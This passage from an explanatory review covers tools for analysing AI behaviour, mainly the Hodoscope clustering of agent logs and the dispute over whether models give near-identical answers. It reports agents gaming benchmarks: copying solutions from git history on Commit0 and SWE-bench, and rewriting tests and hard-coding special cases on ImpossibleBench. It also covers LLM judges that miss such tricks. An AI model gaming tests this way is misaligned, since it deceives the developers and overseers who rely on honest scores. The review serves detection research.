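A reviewer can explore the map freely or follow a ranked list of actions. The first action on a group's list is the one with the largest density difference. After that, Hodoscope repeatedly picks the action with the highest score:

score = weight × distance to the nearest action already picked

The weight runs from 0.1 to 1 where the group is more common than the others, and from 0 to 0.1 where it is less common. Suppose the first pick was an agent reading old code. Another such action has a weight of 1 but is only 0.1 units away, so it scores 0.1. An action in a different red area, with a weight of 0.4 and a distance of 2, scores 0.8 and comes next. An ordinary action with a weight of 0.1 would have to be more than 8 units away to score higher. The list therefore favors dense areas of distinctive behavior without showing the reviewer many near-identical actions.

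Zhong and colleagues write in the tool's documentation that they find the map more effective than the list for people exploring a dataset. The tool also lets users group actions by score instead of by model, so they can compare successful runs with failed ones. This is similar to Domino's search for slices of images that a classifier gets wrong.

### Code hidden in the version history

Commit0 (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which agents write software libraries from scratch. The agents get a specification and a set of tests, and may not copy code from the web. OpenHands, which builds coding agents, includes Commit0 in a public index of model scores and publishes the full logs.

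In each task, the agent gets a real library with most of the code removed and has to rewrite the missing code. But the benchmark did not remove the library's git history, which records every change to the code. An agent could run "git log" to list the earlier versions, open one from before the code was removed, and copy the answer.

Zhong and colleagues found this by comparing the 940 actions of MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, with 17,563 actions by 14 other models. A cluster of git commands stood out. In the few actions they read from it, the agent searched the git history, found the original code and copied it. By a later count, 163 of the model's actions, or 17.3%, were of this kind.

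The repair was to give agents only the latest version of the code, without its history (Neubig, 2026, *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*). OpenHands then ran the models again.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
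| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

The evidence is strong for MiniMax-M2.5. The logs show the copying, and once copying was impossible, the model's score fell by more than half and it took nearly four times as long.

The other four drops are less certain. Every score in the table is a multiple of one sixteenth, which fits the smaller version of Commit0, with 16 libraries. If that version was used, MiniMax-M2.5 went from 8 libraries to 3, and each of the other four models lost exactly two. An agent can easily lose two libraries from one run to the next by chance. The table also covers only the five of 15 models that Zhong and colleagues call affected, so it doesn't show how much scores changed for models that never used the history. The run times support the explanation for MiniMax-M2.1, but DeepSeek's model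 ran faster after the repair, and it should have run slower if copying had been saving it time.

Neubig blames the benchmark's setup rather than the model, which "simply found and exploited an available shortcut". That seems fair as a judgment of MiniMax-M2.5's general ability, but a user who asked for original code would probably want to know that the model tends to copy.

### Two problems that were already known

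The researchers also tried Hodoscope on two cases of cheating that people had already found. NIST, the US standards agency, mentions both cases in a discussion of agents that cheat on evaluations, and notes that more capable models generally cheated more.

One was the same loophole in a different benchmark, SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing real bugs in public software. The first evaluation of the model IQuest-Coder-V1 used outdated copies of the test environment, whose Git history included the future fixes. Hodoscope compared about 4,000 of the model's actions with about 8,000 by four other models. Only 79 of the model's actions, or 2.0%, used "git log", the command that displays this history, but they formed a visible cluster that a reviewer could identify within minutes.

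The other case was ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, because the tests contradict the instructions. The researchers compared about 26,000 of GPT-5's actions on the impossible tasks with about 7,000 on the original, solvable ones. Several kinds of cheating formed separate clusters. GPT-5 rewrote tests, added special cases to the code, and stored hidden information to satisfy a particular test. In one log, a test required a function to behave oddly when it received the same input twice, so the agent made the code keep track of earlier calls. In another, it added a list of object identifiers to match "historical tests" that did not exist.

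Zhong and colleagues had to read 12 actions to find all these strategies, the most in any of the three cases, and each case took less than ten minutes. But Zhong and Raghunathan had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they already knew what cheating on it looked like. Commit0 is better evidence that Hodoscope helps people find something new.

### How much reading it saves

To measure the saving, the researchers wrote strict rules for recognizing clear cases, such as any edit to a test file on ImpossibleBench, and recorded how far down the ranked list the first such case appeared. They averaged the results over ten runs, each with a random half of the actions and a new map. They also removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

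| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without subtracting the other groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any use of density | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With weaker models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Reading at random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope cut the number of actions a reviewer had to read to find cheating by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with reading at random. The number needed at random follows almost directly from how common the cheating was. On Commit0, 17.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions were cases of cheating, so a random reader should find one after about 1 / 0.173, or 6, actions. On ImpossibleBench, where clear cases made up 1.1% of the actions, it should take about 90. Hodoscope therefore saves little reading when cheating is common, and is worth using when cheating is fairly rare but still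 frequent enough to form a cluster.

Subtracting the other groups is central to Hodoscope, but it greatly improved the result only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two cases, the git commands were already dense enough within the model's own actions to appear near the top, so ranking by that density alone worked about as well. Without subtraction, the ImpossibleBench result also varied widely between runs, with an average of 62 and a standard deviation of 72. Subtraction may still help a person reading the map in ways that these numbers don't measure.

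Spreading the picks evenly over the map, without regard to density, did worse than reading actions at random, probably because many of the actions at its edges and in its sparse regions are odd but harmless.

HDBSCAN had a similar problem. The researchers used it to cluster the other groups' actions, then ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fit those clusters. This finds actions that are unlike anything the other models did, but doesn't distinguish something the target group did once from something it did repeatedly. Even with the best minimum cluster size for each dataset, HDBSCAN did worse on SWE-bench than reading actions at random.

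The weaker models were GPT-4o-mini for the summaries and an older OpenAI model for the embeddings. Both date from 2024 and worked about as well as the newer ones. This suggests that weaker models can help monitor a more capable agent, at least when the cheating consists of recognizable commands. They also cost less, though even with the default models, analyzing 11,855 actions from SWE-bench cost about $35, mostly for the summaries.

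These ranks are a best case for a real reviewer. They are positions in the list for the group known to have cheated, but someone investigating Commit0 for the first time would have 15 models to choose from. They also show only where a case first appears, and the reviewer still has to recognize it. On SWE-bench, the rule counted any use of "git log" or "git show", which programmers use every day for legitimate reasons.

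### A judge that called it routine

Recognizing the problem can be hard for a language model too. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a "git log" action from IQuest-Coder-V1 and asked whether it was suspicious. Claude called it "a routine investigation step". When they added a description of the loophole, Claude immediately flagged the same action.

The judge was given little information, and a person shown one "git log" command with no context might well have given the same answer. The researchers found the command suspicious because one model used it much more than the others, and the judge did not have that comparison. This single example shows that a judge reading actions one at a time can miss a new trick, but it does not show how often this happens.

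If a judge can recognize cheating once someone has described it, Hodoscope's discoveries might make judges better. The researchers tested this on ImpossibleBench. They picked six examples of cheating from the map, added a short comment to most of them, and put them in the prompt of four judges that read whole logs. The original prompt already included instructions to look for cheating and never accept changes to tests.

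They measured each judge by AUC, the probability that it gives a random cheating run a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. They also measured the share of cheating runs each judge caught at the threshold where it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs.

| Judge | AUC without examples | AUC with examples | Caught without examples | Caught with examples |
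|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples helped the two weakest judges a little but made the strongest much worse, raising the share of cheating runs it missed from 14% to 42%. The researchers suggest that the examples made the strongest judge focus on particular tricks at the expense of its own broader reasoning. They did not try other examples or a different number of them, so a better selection might avoid this problem.

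A developer would do better to use GPT-5.4-mini without examples than any of the other judges with them. But ImpossibleBench is poorly suited to measuring how much examples help, because rewriting a test is a familiar kind of cheating that a strong judge already recognizes. Examples should be more useful for something like the version-history loophole, which Claude Opus 4.6 missed on its own, but nobody has yet tested this at scale.

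### What a comparison can hide

Hodoscope needs at least two groups, and the choice of groups determines what it can find. If every model on Commit0 had copied from the history equally often, the density difference would have been zero and the cluster would have had no color. A behavior that only a few of the other models share is less of a problem, because the method subtracts the average density of all the other models. Suppose MiniMax-M2.5 has a density of 0.30 at some point on the map, four of the 14 other models have 0.15, and the rest have none. The average of the 14 is about 0.04, so the difference is about 0.26.

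The risk is greater with fewer groups or closely related models. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that similar models have more similar working habits, and so do models trained on another model's output. A developer who compares a new agent only with its predecessor may therefore miss a trick that both have learned. Comparing the same agent on different tasks, as on ImpossibleBench, is one way to avoid this.

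The same work compared ten agents and found that their habits were enough to identify them. Most of these habits, such as preferring one way of searching files, are presumably harmless, so a reviewer can expect many red areas to reflect only differences in style.

A single dangerous action will usually not form a cluster, so Hodoscope may miss it, just as Clio would. Splitting the logs into actions also makes it easy to miss cheating that is spread across several steps, a problem the experiments did not test. An agent could cheat through a series of ordinary steps, such as reading a configuration file, changing a setting and running the tests. Each summary describes only one step, so every step would appear among thousands of legitimate ones.

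Some newer methods do without a comparison group. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates a procedure that social scientists have used for about sixty years to build categories from interviews and field notes. Its system, AutoTraceGT, has language models label what happens in the logs, connect related labels, and combine them into a general account, until more logs add nothing new. On six collections of agent logs, its categories covered 73% to 91% of the kinds of failure that people had listed, and included others that people had missed. The system could reveal a trick that all the agents share, but only if the language model labels it. Hodoscope's map depends less on a language model's judgment, since a command can stand out by its frequency even when its summary sounds innocent.

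### Searching for violations specified in advance

Meerkat also clusters agent logs, but the user first specifies what counts as a violation. The clusters then help organize Meerkat's search for violations. In Hodoscope, the reviewer examines the clusters to decide what might be a violation.

Other tools for agent logs also start from a known concern. Docent turns a user's question into precise criteria and looks for matching cases, and Inspect Scout scans for problems such as a badly configured test environment. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents do by typing commands, has adopted a similar approach for its rankings. According to its *leaderboard integrity update*, an agent will check every successful run for loopholes, such as finding the solution on the internet, and any run that used one will score zero. The team wrote this policy after users had caught several such cases,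 including an agent that downloaded solutions into its own instruction file.

A search of this kind can find a violation that every agent commits, or that one agent commits only once. Hodoscope is likely to miss both. The weakness of the search is that someone has to specify the violation first. The rule "the agent must not copy from the version history" would have caught MiniMax-M2.5, but nobody running Commit0 had thought to write it before Hodoscope's discovery. A broader rule, such as "the agent must not cheat", covers the case in principle, but the searching model then has to classify reading the history as cheating, which Claude Opus 4.6 failed to do. It makes sense for a benchmark operator to use Hodoscope first to find out what agents are doing, and then to search every log for the behaviors that turn out to be violations.

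## The dispute over whether AI metaphors about time form two clusters

Clustering always requires choosing what counts as similar and how finely to group, and these choices can greatly change the number of clusters. In the dispute over AI metaphors about time, one research team saw two clusters, and another found as many as 44 in closely related data.

### River and weaver

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that language models give strikingly similar answers even to questions with no single right answer. (This is not the Jiang who compared models with a sparse autoencoder.) Their best-known example is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". They gave it to each of 25 models 50 times, embedded the 1,250 responses and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. They saw "just two primary clusters", a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around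 time as a weaver. They do not report using an algorithm to count the clusters, so they seem to have counted them by looking at the map.

They also measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. On 100 open-ended prompts, a model's 50 answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to different prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82, and sometimes used the same words. Asked to describe some phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

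### The re-test

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined both the clusters and the similarity. They asked 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for 50 metaphors each about time and eleven other topics. Jiang and colleagues also shared 2,150 earlier responses about time, from 43 models with public weights. These differ from the responses on the original map, which included commercial models such as GPT-4o.

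Three algorithms produced very different numbers of clusters for the metaphors about time. The last column gives results for smaller samples of the earlier responses, because larger collections tend to yield more clusters.

| Algorithm | New responses (750) | Earlier responses (2,150) | Samples of earlier responses (750) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 31 | 42 or 44 | 16–18 |
| HDBSCAN | 11 | 5 | 2–3 |
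| Spectral clustering | 14 | 4 | 1–3 |

Schaeffer and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 read the responses and record what each one compares time to, without using embeddings. River appeared in 80.5% of the new responses, followed by a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%), a weaver (13.6%) and 33 rarer images. The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 responses offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 that committed to one, 85.1% used river, 5.2% pickpocket and 3.9% weaver. In the earlier responses, river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%.

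The two teams agree about the river metaphor. The second cluster is much harder to defend, since weaving is only one of several minor metaphors. Weaving may have been more common on the original map, because the commercial models in the new data used it more often than the open ones did, but it was far less common than the river metaphor in both collections.

### Three ways of counting

The algorithms disagree because each one counts something different. The first fits a mixture model, as Domino does, but with round groups on the surface of a sphere. It tries every number of groups from 1 to 750 and keeps the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

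BIC = p × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here n is the number of responses, L is the likelihood of the data under the model, and p is the number of quantities the model estimates. Extra groups improve the fit, which lowers the BIC, but they also increase p, which raises it. If the river metaphors form a long, irregular patch, covering it with ten round groups may give the lowest BIC.

HDBSCAN can follow a dense region of any shape, so it might count the same ten groups as one.

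Spectral clustering links each response to its 20 nearest neighbors and estimates how many nearly separate pieces the resulting network has. A matrix that describes the network has one eigenvalue of zero for each completely separate piece. The algorithm therefore sorts the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and takes the number before the biggest jump as the number of clusters.

One collection can therefore take 42 round groups to describe, contain 5 dense regions, and split most naturally into 4 pieces. These results can all be correct, and a reader can also be correct in finding one dominant image and 143 others, as Claude did in the earlier responses.

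Two clusters can also be a correct result, depending on the settings. On the earlier responses, HDBSCAN found exactly two clusters when the minimum size was 50, and so did spectral clustering with 50 neighbors instead of 20. Schaeffer and colleagues call these settings deliberately coarse. They say the same of a third case, but the description fits less well there, because HDBSCAN found two clusters with a minimum size of only 10, lower than the 15 in the main analysis. That case used embeddings from the OpenAI model that Jiang and colleagues had used, while the counts in the table use a Google embedding model. The clustering evidence against two clusters is therefore weaker than the number 42 suggests. The labels are better evidence, because they show directly how rare weaving is.

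### What a flat map leaves out

Jiang and colleagues made their map with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A map shows only the first two. In the new data, those two accounted for 25% to 41% of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding model. In the earlier responses about time, they accounted for only 18% to 19%, and reaching 90% took at least 152 dimensions.

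Dropping dimensions can merge clusters. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the map can show only one. Four groups of equal size lie at (−5, −3), (−5, 3), (5, −3) and (5, 3). The first number has a variance of 25 and the second a variance of 9, so PCA keeps the first. The map then retains 74% of the variance but shows two groups instead of four.

But a low percentage doesn't prove that a map is wrong. Suppose two equal groups lie at −5 and 5 on the first number, and 75 other numbers vary at random with a variance of 1 each. The first number accounts for only 25% of the variance (25 out of 100), yet the map would correctly show two groups. The low percentages in the re-test therefore rule out two tight clusters but not two loose ones.

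### What the embedding treats as similar

A clustering algorithm can only group texts whose embeddings are close together. Embedding models typically learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Two answers to the same prompt therefore tend to have similar embeddings even if they express different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect. They had Claude sort responses to 15 prompts by core idea, then compared responses to the same prompt that had different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity between these responses was 0.70, compared with 0.11 for responses to different prompts. When they instead used clustering algorithms to sort responses to 50 prompts, the median was 0.72. Most of the gap between 0.11 and 0.8 may therefore come from answering the same prompt, in the same language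 and at a similar length.

Similarity is also a rather poor guide to whether two responses share an idea. When one pair of responses shares an idea and another pair doesn't, the first pair has the higher similarity about 73% of the time.

The choice of measure can reverse a result even on the same embeddings. Time was the least varied of the twelve topics by average similarity within each model, but among the most varied by the number of directions in which the responses vary. This is because the small differences between river metaphors point in many directions. Similarly, telling the models to write like a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of variety in the embeddings, but the effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

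### What survives of the original claim

Evidence still supports a weaker version of the claim that models give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 within each model in their own data, close to the original result. Similarity also exceeded 0.8 somewhat more often for pairs from the same prompt (28% to 44% of pairs) than for pairs with different ideas (20% to 32%).

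The original study lacked a comparison with people. The University of Washington's Allen School (2026), where much of the team works, suggests that ten people might write ten different metaphors about time. That is a guess, and the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses to three prompts but suspected that language models had written most of the responses.

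*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It compares answers from people and 23 open models to the same 390 prompts in 13 languages. About three people had already answered each prompt. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Answers from a single model were more similar to each other than answers from different people were, both with three embedding models and with a measure that counts only shared four-character strings.

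Comparing different models with different people is fairer. In that comparison, the models' answers were more alike than the people's in 12 of the 13 languages and less alike in Basque. But Davey and colleagues made this comparison with only one embedding model, and the models' answers were about four times as long as the people's. The researchers showed that length did not explain the gap for single models but did not repeat this check across models. These comparisons also don't measure how often people would choose a river as a metaphor for time.

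The two sides also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method meant to increase variety, found that most of the similarity remained, and concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, had already objected in April that no one had shown that the method increased variety. He nevertheless called the similarity "a real and important phenomenon".

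Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between river and weaver "may oversimplify the multidimensional nature of creative expression", and that similarity between embeddings may not capture every kind of variety. They also say they have not established why the responses are similar. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the published evidence does not establish the effect, but they leave open whether it is real.

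### Kleinberg's theorem

A better algorithm would not necessarily settle how many clusters there are. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no rule for turning distances into clusters can meet three reasonable conditions at once:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the clusters unchanged.
- **Richness:** for every possible grouping, some set of distances produces it.
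- **Consistency:** moving items in the same cluster closer together, and items in different clusters further apart, leaves the clusters unchanged.

*How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) points out that a rule can meet any two of these conditions. Each of the following simple rules breaks one, as shown with three items at positions 0, 3 and 10 on a line.

| Rule | Clusters | What goes wrong |
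|---|---|---|
| Join the nearest items until two clusters are left | {0, 3} and {10} | Richness: the rule can never return one cluster or three |
| Join items less than 5 apart | {0, 3} and {10} | Scale invariance: in units a tenth the size, the items are at 0, 30 and 100 and form three clusters |
| Join items less than a quarter of the largest distance apart | {0}, {3} and {10} | Consistency: moving the last item to 20 raises the limit from 2.5 to 5, which joins the first two |

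K-means with a fixed number of clusters breaks richness for the same reason as the first rule.

The theorem doesn't mean that every grouping is equally good. Consistency is the most disputed of the three conditions. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*. Pulling the members of a cluster closer together can reveal two tight groups inside it, but a consistent rule must still return one cluster. A hierarchy of nested clusters can include both the large cluster and the two smaller ones. Kuroda and colleagues prove that hierarchical methods can meet adapted versions of all three conditions.

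Infinitely many methods do so, and none of them produces the most detailed hierarchy in every case. But any finite set of these methods will agree on clusters that are far enough apart. A hierarchy of the metaphors could separate river metaphors from all others at the top level and divide the river metaphors into different kinds below, so an analyst would not have to choose between two clusters and forty.

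### A rare behavior in an average cluster

The number of clusters matters even more when the behavior is rare. Suppose 50 of a chatbot's 100,000 replies are odd in the same way, and an analyst sorts the replies into 100 clusters of 1,000 each. The odd replies will end up together only if the embedding, or a facet like Clio's, reflects what is odd about them. Even if all 50 end up in one cluster, they make up only 5% of it.

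The chance that a describer reading 20 random replies from this cluster sees none of the odd ones is

0.95^20 = 0.36

It sees exactly one 38% of the time, and that one may look like an isolated mistake. It sees two or more only 26% of the time. If the 50 replies are spread evenly across ten clusters, the chance that any of the ten samples contains at least two of them is about 4%.

Sampling 59 replies instead of 20 lowers the chance of missing all the odd ones in the first case from 36% to 5%. Smaller clusters can also help. With 2,000 clusters of 50 replies, the odd ones could have their own cluster, but someone would have to read 2,000 descriptions to find it. The right cluster size is also hard to guess in advance. In Hodoscope, the best minimum cluster size for HDBSCAN ranged from 2 to 256.

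### Checking whether clusters are stable

Analysts often check a grouping by changing their settings and clustering again. A common way to compare the results is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts the pairs of items that share a cluster in both groupings:

ARI = (pairs in both − pairs expected by chance) / (average number of pairs − pairs expected by chance)

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 for identical groupings and around 0 for groupings that agree no more than chance would predict. Grouping the eight invented chatbot replies by topic puts 12 pairs together, and grouping them by behavior puts 7 pairs together. Only two pairs, the medical refusals and the flattering replies about money, are together in both groupings. There are 28 possible pairs, so chance predicts 12 × 7 / 28 = 3 shared pairs. The average of 12 and 7 is 9.5, so the ARI is (2 − 3) / (9.5 − 3), or about −0.15.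 Both groupings are correct, but they agree slightly less than chance would predict.

*Cities cluster into growth regimes that propagate shocks* (2026) includes a typical check of whether clusters depend on the analysis settings. The main analysis kept 80% of the variance and found 17 clusters. Keeping 70% to 90% gave 15 to 19 clusters, with an adjusted Rand index (ARI) above 0.82 in every case. Two other algorithms agreed less closely, with scores of 0.79 and 0.71. The broad groups therefore persist across settings, although their exact boundaries change.

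Schaeffer and colleagues ran HDBSCAN 11,760 times on their own set of responses, using all twelve topics and varying the settings, and found more than two clusters in 89% of the runs. In one series of tests, though, the median number of clusters fell from 32.5 to 4 as the minimum cluster size rose from 5 to 50. The finding of more than two clusters is therefore fairly stable for the new data, but the exact number depends on the settings.

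Stability also doesn't prove that the clusters are real. *Clustering without clusters* (2026), a study of brain recordings, applied a standard method for choosing the number of clusters to mathematical systems whose data form a single connected structure. The method still selected about 4 to 8 clusters, and the cluster centers were highly reproducible. K-means, for example, may cut a long cloud of points in nearly the same places every time, even when the points are spread evenly.

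### Making the choice explicit

Some newer methods build the choice of granularity into the quantity they optimize. One approach, called rate-distortion, gives every grouping a cost:

cost = rate + β × distortion

The rate is the average number of bits needed to record which cluster an item belongs to, so it tends to rise with the number of clusters. Distortion measures how poorly the clusters represent their items, for example by the average squared distance to the cluster's center. The analyst sets β, the importance of detail. These are the costs for the eight replies, using the invented two-number embeddings:

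| Grouping | Rate | Distortion | Cost if β = 1 | Cost if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 0 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 21.00 |
| Two clusters, by topic | 1 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 3.06 |
| Six clusters, by topic and behavior | 2.5 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The best of these groupings has two clusters if β is 1 and six if β is 3. The analyst still has to choose β, but can report its value and show how the best grouping changes with it.

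*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, presented at ICML in 2026, uses an objective of this kind to group many possible continuations of one prompt. The objective balances the meaning of each continuation and the internal model activity that led to it against the granularity of the clusters. The method found groups that methods using only one kind of information had missed. When the researchers changed the internal activity linked to a group, the model's answers shifted as expected from the groups. This is stronger evidence than stability because it tests whether a group corresponds to something in the model.

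With written categories, researchers can instead record every decision to merge. Claude first listed 42 images of time in the new metaphors. For each merger, Schaeffer and colleagues' procedure then required a written reason and a separate review by another instance of the model. Five mergers, such as "scroll" into "book", left 37 images. The procedure kept "ocean" and "tide" separate from "river". A reader who disagrees can combine them and recount, but that would only make river more dominant. No grouping the researchers examined produced a second image nearly as common as river.

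## Two methods for ruling out false discoveries

A describer can produce a long list of claims about a chosen grouping, and some will look true only by chance. Suppose two identical copies of a chatbot answer the same prompts, and a describer proposes 200 differences between them. None of the differences is real, but if a researcher tests each one on fresh replies and accepts every p-value below 0.05, about ten will pass (200 × 0.05). The resulting list of ten plausible differences, each with a p-value, would look much like a report of real ones.

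### Testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it

The problem gets worse if the researcher tests the hypotheses on the same replies that suggested them, as D5's significance filter did. Say the describer considers 50 unrelated traits of the two identical copies and reports only the one with the most striking difference. The chance that at least one of the 50 reaches a p-value below 0.05 by luck is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, so the reported trait will look significant that often on the original replies but only 5% of the time on fresh ones.

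Statisticians call this double dipping. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, traces concern about it to the 1940s and quotes a statistician who in 1992 called the practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community". Double dipping remains common in neuroscience, genomics and ecology.

*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) disputes the usual diagnosis. It argues that using one result both to suggest a hypothesis and to support it is circular reasoning, a theoretical mistake that doesn't change the test's error rate. The 92% figure is simple arithmetic and holds under either diagnosis. On the paper's view, a second test on the same data is fine if its result is independent of the first. That exception is valid, but it doesn't help a describer that picks the largest of many differences and then tests that same difference.

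Testing on fresh data normally guards against false discoveries, but it fails for some claims about clusters. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) shows that when an algorithm has defined two clusters, an ordinary test of whether their averages differ gives far too many false positives, even if the researcher forms the clusters on one dataset and tests them on another. For example, if replies are spread evenly along a friendliness scale from 0 to 10, with no groups, k-means with two clusters will cut the scale at about 5. Fresh replies assigned to the nearer center will then average about 2.5 in one cluster and 7.5 in the other, and a few dozen replies will make that difference highly statistically significant. The clusters differ in friendliness only because the algorithm used friendliness to form them.

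Gao and colleagues correct for this by measuring how unusual the difference is among datasets that would have produced the same clusters. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) extends the idea to clusters of a neural network's learned embeddings, which are more like the clusters used in this field. *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering* (2024) describes the same problem in biology, where genes can seem to differ in activity between cell types that are themselves spurious.

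Comparing two models on the same prompts avoids this problem if the clusters contain only prompts, because the grouping then cannot favor either model.

### The false discovery rate

Held-out data still leaves the ten lucky findings out of 200. The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 200 hypotheses would need a p-value below 0.00025. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but it also rejects many true ones. Someone looking for leads can usually tolerate a few mistakes on a long list, and so may prefer to limit the share that are false:

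false discovery proportion = false discoveries / all discoveries

The false discovery rate is the proportion of discoveries that are false, averaged over many repetitions of the whole study. The proportion counts as zero if there are no discoveries. A rate of 5% doesn't mean that 5% of any particular list is false, since one list may contain no mistakes and another several.

Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard way to control this rate in 1995. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and gives each rank *i* its own limit, where *q* is the rate the researcher will accept:

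limit for rank i = (i / m) × q

The procedure finds the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit and accepts that hypothesis and every one ranked above it. With ten hypotheses and a rate of 5%, it might go like this:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
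| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7–10 | Above 0.1 | 0.035–0.050 | No | No |

The procedure accepts four hypotheses, including the second, even though it exceeds its limit. Six would pass without a correction, and only one would pass with Bonferroni. The limits loosen as discoveries accumulate because a longer list can contain more mistakes without raising the proportion of false discoveries. When the chatbots are identical, every discovery is false, so this proportion is 1 whenever the list isn't empty. To keep the average proportion at or below 5%, the procedure must report no discoveries in at least 19 out of 20 studies.

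According to the review *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the guarantee holds when the p-values are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. The dependence between hypotheses about behavior is more complicated. For example, "uses more tables" and "writes longer paragraphs" may be tested on the same replies and be negatively correlated.

### One hypothesis for each group of prompts

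Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure in their blind comparison of a model before and after a change. They cluster the prompts by meaning, unless the prompts already come in categories. GPT-5 then writes one hypothesis of up to about 100 words for each cluster. The judge, a cheaper Qwen3 model, rates from 0 to 100 how well each reply to a held-out prompt fits the description of the first version.

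A Mann-Whitney test checks whether replies from the first version tend to get higher ratings. Suppose the first version's replies get 80, 60 and 55, and the second's get 70, 50 and 20. The first version's reply has the higher rating in seven of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 7/9, or 0.78. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that neither version tends to get higher ratings. If the ratings had nothing to do with the version, all 20 ways of dividing them into two groups of three would be equally likely. Four of those give an AUC at least this high, so the p-value is 0.2, which is weak evidence of a difference. The real tests used 80 to 400 ratings per hypothesis, and the whole process cost about nine cents per hypothesis. The researchers apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5% to all the hypotheses from one set of prompts.

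In the test with 36 planted personas, the method recovered the persona in every run, and an average of 65% of prompt groups revealed it. An interest in influencing the world appeared in 88% of groups and opposition to LGBTQ rights in 10%, probably because the model was reluctant to express that opposition. Atheism and support for gun rights fell in between and tended to appear only when the prompts touched on related subjects. These percentages depend on a language model's judgment of whether a hypothesis names the persona. In a sample of 60, the model agreed with one human rater 83% of the time and with another 77% of the time, while the two humans agreed with each other 77% of the time.

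Nearly every group of prompts (34.6 of 35 on average) produced a hypothesis that passed the test, including the 35% that didn't name the planted trait. Hypotheses that named the trait had an average AUC of 0.96, and those that missed it still averaged 0.90. So a description can be wrong even if it passes a blind test on held-out data, survives the correction, and separates the two models very well.

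The way the researchers planted the personas suggests how this can happen. A hidden instruction told the altered copy to answer like a particular kind of person and to present the opinions as its own. In a published example, the unaltered copy replies that, as an AI, it has no personal opinions. The hypothesis that one copy answers as a neutral AI and the other as a person with opinions would probably distinguish the two copies for any of the 36 personas. It would be true, but a developer couldn't learn from it whether the altered copy was answering as a Buddhist or a narcissist.

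### Three real changes to models

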